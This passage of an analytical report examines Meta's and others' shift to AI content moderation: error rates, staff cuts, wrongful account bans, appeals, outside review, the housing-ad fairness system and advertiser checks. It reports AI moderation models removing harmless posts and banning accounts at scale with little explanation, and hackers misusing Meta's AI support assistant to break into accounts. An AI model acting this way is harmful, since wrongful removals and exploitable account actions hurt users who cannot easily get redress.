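| All posts | 100 | 87 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the smaller languages. If Meta tested those languages separately, the AI would fail the company's standard, which requires a model to do better in every test. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Users can learn from this whether the software covers their language, but not how well it works in that language.

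The result can also depend on who decides the correct answers. In late 2025 Meta reported a rise in the prevalence of nudity and violent content on its platforms, and said this was largely because it had improved reviewers' training and procedures, which changed how they labelled the samples. If better training can noticeably change the measured amount of nudity, it could also change a 13% difference between people and software. The models also learned from past human decisions, so if reviewers had long misunderstood a slang term, and similar reviewers wrote the test answers, a model would get credit for repeating their mistake.

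Even if the new models do reduce mistakes by 13%, many would remain. According to Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts*, Meta estimated that more than 87% of removals on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025 were correct, so up to 13% were wrong. Reducing that share by 13% would bring it to about 11%. This is only a rough guide to what the new models might achieve, because the removals include some made by older software.

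Meta also estimated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. That could still mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. Social Media Today notes that Meta was removing far less content by then, which would reduce them even if its software had not improved.

### What Meta's employees say

Several Meta employees, speaking anonymously, gave the Guardian a much less favourable account in November 2026, which Știrile ProTV retells in detail. They said that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or even two-thirds. One employee had tried several times to discuss a problem with a team, only to find that Meta had disbanded it. The cuts affected full-time staff who handled complicated cases as well as lower-paid contractors. In March, Meta had said that it planned to strengthen its specialised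 teams.

The employees also said that the AI has trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and often removes posts that should stay up. The Financial Times's sources similarly said that the models blocked or hid harmless content, and that Meta was introducing them too quickly and without adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejects this. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, so some people may have spoken to both.

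These accounts are better evidence of the staff cuts than of the software's error rate. Employees know whether a team still exists, but they are more likely to hear about mistakes than about correct decisions, because a user whose post stays up has no reason to contact anyone. Worry about their own jobs may also affect what they say. They can identify a type of mistake, but without a sample of decisions they can't show that human moderators would have made fewer.

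The employees argued that software's mistakes can spread much further because it works so much faster than people, which is compatible with Meta's figures. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per post but examines over 15% more posts than the reviewers did, it makes more mistakes in total. A model that misunderstands a slogan can also remove every post containing it in an afternoon, while a reviewer who misunderstands it affects only the posts she sees. The employees thought such repeated mistakes had contributed to sudden waves of account removals.

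Staff can correct a repeated mistake in bulk, as Facebook did in 2020, but an employee who notices one cannot report it to the responsible team if that team no longer exists.

The employees also said that they could not rule out political bias in the system's design, and one said that AI gives Meta "plausible deniability". This is a suspicion rather than evidence, and Meta calls such claims baseless. Their example, a change in late 2023 that showed users far fewer posts by Palestinians, came well before the 2026 rollout. They added that Meta's mixture of language models and older algorithms has thousands of constantly changing settings and is opaque even to staff. If so, Meta may struggle to explain a removal to the user even when it wants to.

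### Banned accounts and failed appeals

In July 2026 the New York Times described several people who had lost accounts. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) retells the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never told her which post was the problem.

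Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Hackers took over her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence of how accurate the new models are, and better software might have prevented some of the bans. Meta says that in one early test, its AI recognised an account takeover from a login in a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless on its own. A system like that might have protected Rodney's accounts from misuse.

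The cases are more useful as evidence about appeals. Meta had said that people would make the final decision on disabled accounts. The Next Web describes Hanson's appeal as automated, but a person may have rejected it without telling her which post had broken the rules. She had no way to tell which had happened, and either way she got no explanation or chance to correct a specific mistake.

Five cases chosen by journalists can't show how common wrongful bans are. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals, but some may have signed in support of others. McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision*, a comment on the Oversight Board's ruling on disabled accounts, that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. 60,000 wrongful bans would be only 0.006% of one billion, but many of the disabled accounts are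 probably fake, so the share of real people whom Meta bans by mistake must be higher. Nobody outside the company can calculate that share.

EFF's *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* describes accounts that Meta restored only after press attention or help from someone with a personal connection inside the company. This was always unfair to users without such connections. The employees who spoke to the Guardian said that even people who know someone at Meta now find it much harder to reach anyone who can help.

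Meta also automated part of its customer support in March 2026, when it launched an AI assistant worldwide that answers questions about accounts, usually within five seconds, and can carry out some requests. In May hackers misused the assistant to attack Instagram accounts. The Next Web reported 34,000 accounts and Social Media Today about 20,000, perhaps because one counted the accounts that hackers targeted and the other those they broke into. Human support staff can also be tricked, but everyone who discovers a weakness in a single program can exploit it until the company fixes it.

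### Counting account removals

Repro Uncensored, a campaign group that records online censorship, has counted many more cases than the newspapers. The Guardian reported 210 removals of accounts from Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Infobae, however, explains that the 657 incidents occurred across all platforms and 44 countries, and that 514 were on Meta's platforms. The corrected figure still puts the monthly average at about five times that of 2025, rather than more than six times.

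Some of the increase may come from better reporting. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the 2025 figure covers groups working on gender, health and justice, and Repro Uncensored had counted only 81 such incidents in 2024. News coverage could have led more people to contact Repro Uncensored, which may also have begun to record a wider range of cases. CIVICUS LENS's *SOCIAL MEDIA* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored helps people recover their accounts and takes legal action against technology companies. This work gives it good access to cases but also an interest in finding them.

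Not every incident was a mistake. Repro Uncensored said that Meta had suspended more than 100 queer and creative accounts in April 2026. Meta reviewed 51 accounts listed in one of the group's Instagram posts and said that most were active again and three had never existed, according to The Advocate's *Instagram censorship crackdown sparks alarm among LGBTQ+ creators*. It acknowledged that it had suspended some accounts by mistake and quickly reinstated them, but defended its ban on a sex toy retailer with over 700,000 followers, which it said had broken its solicitation rules more than three times.

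AI didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, either. During the second round of Brazil's presidential election, Meta restricted or suspended several accounts that supported President Lula. It said that most of its account removals in Brazil were to comply with court orders or election rules. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) links to a news report of the company's apology. The apology suggests that the suspension was a mistake, but it doesn't show whether a language model, an older classifier or a person made it.

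The timing is also hard to interpret. A wave of removals that affected more than 50 organisations began in October 2025, five months before Meta announced its plan. Language models could have contributed if they had already taken over half of the review requests in 2025, as The Decoder reports, but probably not if Meta only began using them for enforcement in 2026. Meta could help settle this by publishing which system made each decision.

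In the group's data, users reported an appeal in 296 cases, of which only 98 have a documented answer. Nobody knows whether a person or a program wrote those answers. Some users may have received a reply without telling the group, but if even half of the other 198 heard nothing, about a third of the people who appealed never got an answer.

### Automated reviews of new products

Meta has also reduced human review of its own products before release. Teams of reviewers used to assess whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false information, and Meta could not release it to billions of people until they approved it. Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents for NPR in May 2025 showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments.

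Under the new process, the team developing a product fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request it.

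Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent and false content. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland was to keep making decisions about products and data for users in the European Union, so those users may have kept more protection.

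There is a reasonable case for automating some of this work. Many updates are minor, and reviewers who don't have to examine every one have more time for serious risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work, but that people still needed to check the systems.

The weakness is that product teams decide which projects need a person's review. Meta judges these teams partly on how fast they launch, and a manual review delays the launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises. A team could also answer every question honestly but miss a danger it had never thought of, and the AI would then be working from the same incomplete information.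 Audits may find such failures only after the launch.

A human review of a product can be worth much more than a review of a single post. If a faulty feature does an average of one cent of harm to each of a billion people, the total harm is $10 million. If one human review in a hundred prevents such a fault, each review is worth $100,000 on average. Meta has far fewer products than posts to review, so it would save much less by cutting product reviewers than by cutting moderators. Speed was therefore probably the more important motive. A former employee thought cutting these reviewers could be self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.

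### Cuts at TikTok and X

TikTok has also reduced its moderation staff as it relies more on AI. In July 2026 it announced plans to cut about 300 jobs in Ireland (Moise, 2026, *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*). More than 400 trust and safety employees had left its London offices the year before. The company said it would also create hundreds of specialised jobs in Dublin and offer some of the affected staff other positions, so the net loss may be smaller.

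To support its plan, TikTok said that automated systems had detected and deleted about 97% of the content it removed between January and April 2026. This figure shows how removals were divided between software and people, not how accurate the software is. If software removes 970 videos and people remove 130, the software's share is 88%. If TikTok then cuts its staff and people remove only 30, the share rises to 97%, although the software is no better and 100 violations may have stayed up. TikTok also said that 99% of the content its AI removed came down before any user reported it, but this doesn't show how many violations the AI missed or how many videos it removed by mistake.

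Former TikTok moderators said that the software often mistook fingers held in the shape of a gun for a real one, and stains on a wall for blood. It also had trouble with comments that used emoji combinations as a code. These examples suggest what kind of posts TikTok should include when it tests the software, though they don't give an error rate.

X made its cuts earlier, after Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, in October 2022. It told Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that by May 2023 it had reduced its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide and by 45% in the Asia-Pacific region. It had also become 20% slower to respond to user reports about hateful posts and 75% slower for hateful direct messages. The number or difficulty of the reports may have changed too, so the staff cuts may not explain the whole slowdown. Response times would be a poor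 way to judge the changes at Meta and TikTok, because software can answer a report within seconds even if its decision is wrong.

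## Whether appeals and outside review correct moderation errors

Under Meta's 2026 automation plan, people will still make the final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. A platform that checks fewer decisions before they take effect relies more on users to report mistakes afterwards. Besides going to court, users can appeal to the platform, to Meta's Oversight Board or, in the European Union, to an out-of-court dispute body certified under the Digital Services Act.

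| | Platform's own appeal (EU) | Oversight Board | Out-of-court dispute body (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People whose post or account the platform restricted, or who reported a post that stayed up | Meta's users, after an appeal to Meta, and Meta itself; the Board picks the cases | The same people as for the platform's own appeal |
| Who decides | The platform | The Board's members | An independent body |
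| Must a person take part? | Yes, qualified staff must supervise | Yes | Staff examine the content if the platform provides it |
| Is the result binding? | Yes | Rulings are, recommendations aren't | No |

### Appeals to the platform

Platforms handle most disputes internally. They reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users contested in the first two years of the Digital Services Act. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on, or 39%. The platforms reported these figures themselves, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total.

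The Act doesn't set a minimum time for each decision, so a platform could meet its deadlines while barely reviewing each case, and the overturn rate wouldn't show this.

Meta now also estimates its error rate for removals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff re-examine a sample of removed posts and count how many broke the rules, sometimes with two people judging the same post and a third settling disagreements. By this measure, more than 90% of removals on Facebook were correct in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

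The share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell to about 8%, from as much as 13% in the third quarter of 2025. This is an improvement for Instagram's users if Meta's staff label the samples correctly. But the measure leaves out violations that Meta missed, and part of the improvement could have come from Meta removing only the clearer violations.

### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a permanently disabled account

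Since it began work in 2020, the Board has heard from users who lost their accounts, but its charter doesn't let it take their appeals. In 2026 it reviewed a permanent account ban for the first time, after Meta referred one as a pilot.

In 2025, Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Oversight Board agreed with Meta's decision in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026), but it was seriously concerned that Meta had not reviewed the threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew. Those employees passed on her complaints twice. Meta removed only a post that insulted her the first time, and identified the threats the second time.

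More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who had lost accounts and didn't understand why or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others had lost accounts after strangers took them over. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta's premium support but got no useful help. Some of them then lost the new account too, because Meta doesn't allow banned users to open another.

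People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments can't show how often Meta bans people by mistake. They are better evidence of how appeals work. Many users said Meta rejected their appeals within moments, so it seems unlikely that a person read them.

The Board responded with principles for the whole industry. Platforms should promptly tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is, how to appeal and what part automation played, and users should still be able to see this after losing the account. Users should also be able to give written reasons for an appeal. The Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if the platform runs the case through "the same automated process" again. It wants platforms to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where a user can lose an account over a single violation.

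None of this obliges Meta to change anything. Meta has committed to answer the Board's formal recommendations publicly, but the Board made none because the case was a pilot. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta promised in January to implement the Board's decision, but the decision left the ban in place. McConnell, a Board member, credits Meta with already working on some of the problems, for example through its AI support assistant, which can explain why Meta removed a post and how to appeal.

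Meta also chose an easy case for the pilot, one with explicit threats and a long record of violations. A case brought by someone who denied posting the material would better test whether the Board can correct a wrongful ban.

### When a recommendation counts as carried out

The Board often states what Meta must do before the Board will consider a recommendation implemented. Meta reports its progress under its own labels, which can give a very different impression.

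By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations. Meta says it has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it can. That figure doesn't show how many it has carried out, because a recommendation counts even if Meta explores it and then drops it.

In an appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta marked 21 recommendations as complete, though it labelled only four as being implemented fully and the other 17 in part. One of the 17 was to notify Instagram users when Meta puts a warning screen over their posts. The Board's test for completion was that Meta confirm it was sending these notices in every language Instagram supports. Meta marked the recommendation complete while acknowledging that it doesn't explicitly notify users about the screens.

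Another recommendation concerned a data library for researchers. The Board wanted a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could reasonably continue their work using the library. Meta described improvements to the library and marked the recommendation "complete", but gave no survey result. The label therefore seems to mean that Meta has finished the work it was willing to do, whether or not it has met the Board's test.

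Partial changes can still help users. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) credits the Board's guidance with more specific notices to people whose posts Meta removes after a government report. Over a year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Outsiders cannot easily assess some other changes because Meta shares the evidence with the Board confidentially.

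The recommendation most relevant to human review came in a 2021 case, when the Board asked Meta to prioritise human review of appeals that rely on an exception to the rules, such as one for satire. In such appeals, software may detect a forbidden phrase but not the satire. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

### Disputes outside the platform

The European Commission reports that out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, lets users submit disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube for free. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 lists more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible (Appeals Centre Europe, 2026). The centre received nine times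 as many eligible disputes in the last month of that period as in the first.

The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and the Centre's staff judge whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after examining the content | 1,193 | 12% |
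| Disagreed with the platform after examining the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine. Including defaults, users won 88% of the time, but most of those wins were defaults, which don't show whether the platform had made a mistake.

Defaults are most common in disputes about suspended accounts, where users have the most to lose. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind but had examined the content in fewer than 150 by the end of March 2026. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, and some sent only the short biography from the user's profile. YouTube told Courthouse News that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data. The concern was legitimate, but YouTube and the Centre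 have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has begun to send content, so platforms can solve the problem.

The Centre sided with the user in about 35% of the account cases it could examine. Platforms may usually be right to suspend accounts, or they may tend to send the Centre the content when they have a strong case. The Centre could examine fewer than 3% of the eligible account disputes, which is too few to tell.

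The 59% figure isn't an error rate either. Nearly half of the decisions the Centre could examine were about posts that platforms had left up after users reported them as hate speech. Campaign groups that know the rules well submitted many of these cases. For removed posts, the Centre overturned 55% of Facebook's decisions and 47% of Instagram's, while Meta's own samples suggest only 8% or 9% of its removals are wrong. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because people are more likely to dispute a removal if they have a good case.

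Even when the Centre finds a mistake, the platform may not correct it. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared black players to monkeys. When the Centre published its report, it had examined 20 of the comments and found that Meta should have removed all of them, but several were still online. In another case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude although it complied with Meta's rules, and Meta restored it about three months after the dispute began.

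The Act requires platforms to engage with the dispute bodies in good faith, and Courthouse News suggests that repeated refusals to provide evidence could attract regulators' attention. Platforms still don't consistently tell the Centre whether they have carried out its decisions, so it can't calculate a compliance rate.

The Centre also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board had these problems, so the Centre couldn't have helped them even if they lived in the EU.

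### What share of removals each route reaches

Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. If these were less than 10% of Facebook removals and 13% of Instagram removals, as Meta's accuracy figures indicate, Meta removed at least 490 million posts that quarter, or nearly 2 billion a year at the same rate.

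The EU complaint totals are a poor measure of how often users appeal removals to the platforms themselves, because they include complaints about posts that stayed up and 17.8 million complaints to Google Search. YouTube's figures for spring 2020 are clearer, at 29 appeals per 1,000 removals, but they are old and come from an unusual period.

Appeals Centre Europe received about 2,000 eligible disputes over removed posts in a year. If only one in twenty of Meta's removals happened in the EU, that would be about 98 million a year. The Oversight Board's 2025 cases are numbered up to at least 43, so a generous assumption is that it decides 100 cases a year, all about removals.

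| Route | Reaches roughly |
|---|---|
| Platform's own appeal (YouTube, spring 2020) | 1 removal in 34 |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 1 removal in 50,000 |
| Oversight Board | 1 removal in 20 million |

The Centre's figure is too favourable because its 2,000 disputes include some about TikTok and YouTube, while the 98 million removals are Meta's alone. Few people in the EU may know the Centre exists. It says platforms do too little to tell users about dispute bodies, and it received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months. Facebook had 264 million active users in the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, so the Centre received about one eligible dispute for every 51,000 users.

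The Board can be worth having if one ruling changes how Meta treats millions of posts, since it was never meant to correct errors one by one. Its value depends heavily on whether Meta carries out the Board's recommendations.

### Can appeals replace review before a decision?

A good economic argument for relying on appeals is that reviewers who check every decision spend most of their time on correct ones. Appeals direct them to doubtful cases and may include information the software never had.

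Suppose a platform makes 1,000 automated decisions and 50 are wrong. If checking every decision costs $2 each and catches 60% of the errors, as in the original cost model, the platform corrects 30 errors for $2,000, or about $67 each. Now suppose it reviews only appeals, and that 15 of the 50 wrongly treated people appeal, along with 15 people who did break the rules. If a careful review costs $10 per appeal and 12 of the wrongly treated people win, the platform corrects 12 errors for $300, or $25 each.

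Appeals cost much less per correction in this example, but they leave 38 errors uncorrected, compared with 20 under prior review. To match prior review, three-quarters of the wrongly treated people would have to appeal. Meta's and YouTube's figures suggest this is unrealistic. If 9% of removals are wrong, as on Facebook, every 1,000 removals include 90 mistakes. At YouTube's rate of 29 appeals per 1,000 removals, appeals could correct at most about a third of those mistakes, even if every appeal was justified and succeeded.

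People may not appeal because they think it hopeless, or because they don't care enough about one deleted comment to fill in a form. Language can also be an obstacle. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content in most EU languages, but users must fill in its form in one of seven languages, which don't include Romanian or Greek.

A more basic limit is that appeals cannot prevent harm that happens before a decision is reversed. The Centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision. A shop that loses €3,000 a week while its account is closed would have lost about €28,000 by then, and the platform could still refuse to reopen the account. If half the harm of an average mistake happens before the platform reverses it, appeals can prevent at most half the harm, even if every wrongly treated person appeals and wins. Reviewing decisions before they take effect would prevent more harm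 if it caught 60% of the errors.

Appeals work even less well for under-enforcement. The target of a threat may never see it, and only people who reported a post can contest a decision to leave it up. The journalist in the Board's case knew about the threats and still needed contacts inside Meta.

The case for appeals is therefore strongest where the harm is small and a quick reversal can undo most of it, such as when a platform hides an ordinary comment for a few hours. Platforms have good reason to pay for a person to review account bans and threats of violence first, because the case for appeals is weakest there.

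### Whether a reversal changes the system

An appeal is more valuable if the platform also fixes the cause of the mistake. Meta keeps banks of forbidden images and videos, and its software searches other posts for copies. One harmless cartoon in a bank can lead to many wrongful removals, and restoring one user's post doesn't restore the others.

In a 2022 case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia, the Board asked Meta to set a time limit for taking wrongly banked content out of the system. Meta now pauses removals when an image produces unusually many matches, so that staff can check it. If they don't finish in time, Meta permanently stops removing copies of that image. This process can prevent thousands of mistakes at once, although it may miss a wrongly banked image that few people post. It could also leave a widely shared terrorist video online if too few staff are available.

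The Board also asked Meta to use past overturn rates in deciding how quickly and severely to act on suspect posts, and Meta has since built a dashboard that includes them. Meta argues that these rates shouldn't determine enforcement on their own because they leave out some exceptions to its rules. That is reasonable, but a high rate for one language would still be a good reason to draw a random sample of decisions in that language.

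Disputes taken to outside bodies can reveal such patterns too. The Slovak association digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe examples of hate speech, mostly in Slovak, that the platforms' filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. The Centre found that 84% of those it could examine broke the platforms' rules. A platform could use these examples to test and retrain its software. But the Centre has sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out.

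## Tests of fixes imposed on advertising and hiring systems

An appeal helps only people who know that a system has made a decision about them. Someone who never sees an advert for a flat can't tell that software showed it to other people instead, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software scored the application. Some governments have therefore imposed checks that don't depend on appeals. There is evidence on how three of them worked: a US settlement over housing adverts on Facebook, identity checks for advertisers in Taiwan and Singapore, and a New York City law on hiring software.

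### How Meta rebalances the audience for a housing advert

A landlord can advertise a flat to everyone within 20 miles and still reach mostly women, because Meta's software shows adverts more often to people it predicts will click. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its delivery of housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

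The system compares two figures for each group of users. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views that this advert has received. The eligible ratio is based on everyone who fits the landlord's criteria, and is the group's share of all the adverts those people saw on Meta in the past 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

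Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, and the first 1,000 views of the ad for the flat went to 650 women and 350 men. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15), or 15%, so 150 of the 1,000 views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio. If the next 1,000 views go to 450 women and 550 men, the overall split becomes 55 to 45 and the variance falls to 5%.

The system changes who sees a landlord's advert by adjusting the landlord's bids in Meta's auction, where an advert's total is its bid times the chance of a response, plus its quality score. Suppose the bid to show a flat to one man is $10, the chance that he responds is 2% and the quality score is 0.05. The flat's advert has a total of 0.25 and loses to a shoe advert with 0.27. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.29 and he sees the flat's advert instead.

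Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they and other Meta engineers built this system. The program that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user and learns which groups have had too few views, but it doesn't receive the user's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the result is the same as if it had used those attributes. To measure the variance by race, Meta has to estimate users' race from their surnames and postcodes. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

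### What the reviewer could check

The settlement requires a set share of housing adverts, rather than all of them, to reach an audience with a variance of no more than 10%. A smaller share must have a variance of no more than 5%. The targets rose in stages during 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks Meta's results. The table combines figures from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024) for adverts with more than 1,000 views.

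| Share of housing adverts within the limit | Target, early 2023 | Result, January to April 2023 | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% limit | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% limit | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% limit | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% limit | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but about one in seven of these adverts still exceeded the 10% limit for race in mid-2024, which the settlement allowed.

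Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but it used totals that Meta supplied, so it checked Meta's arithmetic and not the totals themselves. Guidehouse also ran invented data through Meta's method, with and without the privacy noise. Without noise, 54.2% of the invented adverts were within the 5% limit. With noise, an average of 32.9% were, so the noise made Meta's results look worse. It also made the figures for single adverts erratic. One advert's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data, so the measure would be a poor guide to whether a particular landlord's advert had a fair audience.

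### An outside test of the same system

Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by researchers with no such tie to Meta. They bought 36 pairs of adverts and ran each advert for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Running a housing advert without declaring it as one would have broken Meta's rules, so they took adverts for golf, a hair product, universities, insurance and financial products, and declared one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on.

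In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, falling below 5% in 15 pairs. The system had less to correct for sex, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of those 18 adverts without the system.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adverts that had gone through the system. If the system gives different adverts similar audiences, each advert will be close to that average even if the average is far from the true eligible ratio. The test is therefore good evidence that very different adverts ended up with similar audiences, but weaker evidence that those audiences were the ones the settlement calls for.

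The cost comparison doesn't depend on that estimate. With the system on, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw the advert less. If the same happens with housing, Meta may be making access to flats more equal partly by showing the adverts to fewer people.

A simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each, nearly always reached more people in each group than Meta's system did. Landlords rarely know the race of the people they advertise to, so Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the estimates of race it already makes.

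Imana and colleagues also found two gaps in the settlement itself. It counts views instead of people, so if the eligible audience is half men and half women, an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also gives every advert the same weight. In a sample of almost 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race without correcting most of what people see, though the researchers don't show that it did.

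Meta has voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, where the settlement sets no target. When the researchers declared the hair-product advert as a housing advert, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. The share was 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit advert, compared with 60% to 65% without the system. The test used one advert with three audiences, but it suggests that the legal targets mattered more than the software.

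The settlement gave nobody the job of examining individual adverts. One program corrects another, and a family that never saw an advert for a flat has no one to complain to. The settlement did establish oversight of the system as a whole. Meta had to change how it delivers adverts and report regularly to the government, and a court could settle disputes about what information Meta had to provide. That arrangement was due to run only until 27 June 2026.

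### Identity checks for advertisers

To apply its 95% threshold for banning advertisers, Meta must estimate how likely each one is to be a fraud. An identity check doesn't need that estimate because the platform only has to establish who is paying. Knowing this makes it harder for a banned fraudster to return under an invented name.

Google began introducing checks for all advertisers in 2020 and had verified more than 90% of them by 2025. Meta's staff estimated that doing the same would cost about $2 billion and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. According to internal documents in Reuters stories reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta decided to check all advertisers only where a law required it. Meta's spokesman, Stone, denies that the company tries to stall regulation. He says that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's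 revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

Taiwan passed such a law in 2023, requiring platforms to verify people who advertise financial products, and extended it to all advertisers in 2024. Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. They calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed Meta's total profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to comply. In the cost model, Taiwan had raised the operator's share of the harm until checking advertisers cost less than not checking them.

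Before the rule, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its policies on false advertising or banned products. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam adverts by up to 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported much larger falls over the past year, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for adverts that impersonate someone.

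Both accounts may be right. The ministry counted two types of scam over a longer period, during which Taiwan also started scanning Meta's adverts with its own software and opened a portal for public reports. Verification probably can't explain most of a 96% fall. In one of Meta's analyses, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had given their details. If those figures are totals, a third of the bad adverts came from advertisers who had passed a check, and blocking all the unverified advertisers would remove at most two-thirds.

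Criminals can also get past the checks. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that advertisers there used stolen accounts and generated fake documents with AI.

### Where the blocked adverts went

Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. Meta's experiments showed that if an advertiser couldn't reach users in Taiwan, the delivery software used the money to show the same adverts elsewhere. A document from March 2025 noted that revenue had been "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move there too.

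The documents don't show how many of the blocked scam views moved to other countries. If Taiwan blocked 290 of every 1,000 scam views and 80% of those reappeared abroad, the worldwide total would fall by only 58. People in Taiwan would still get the full benefit of the law, but people in countries without such a law would see 232 more scams.

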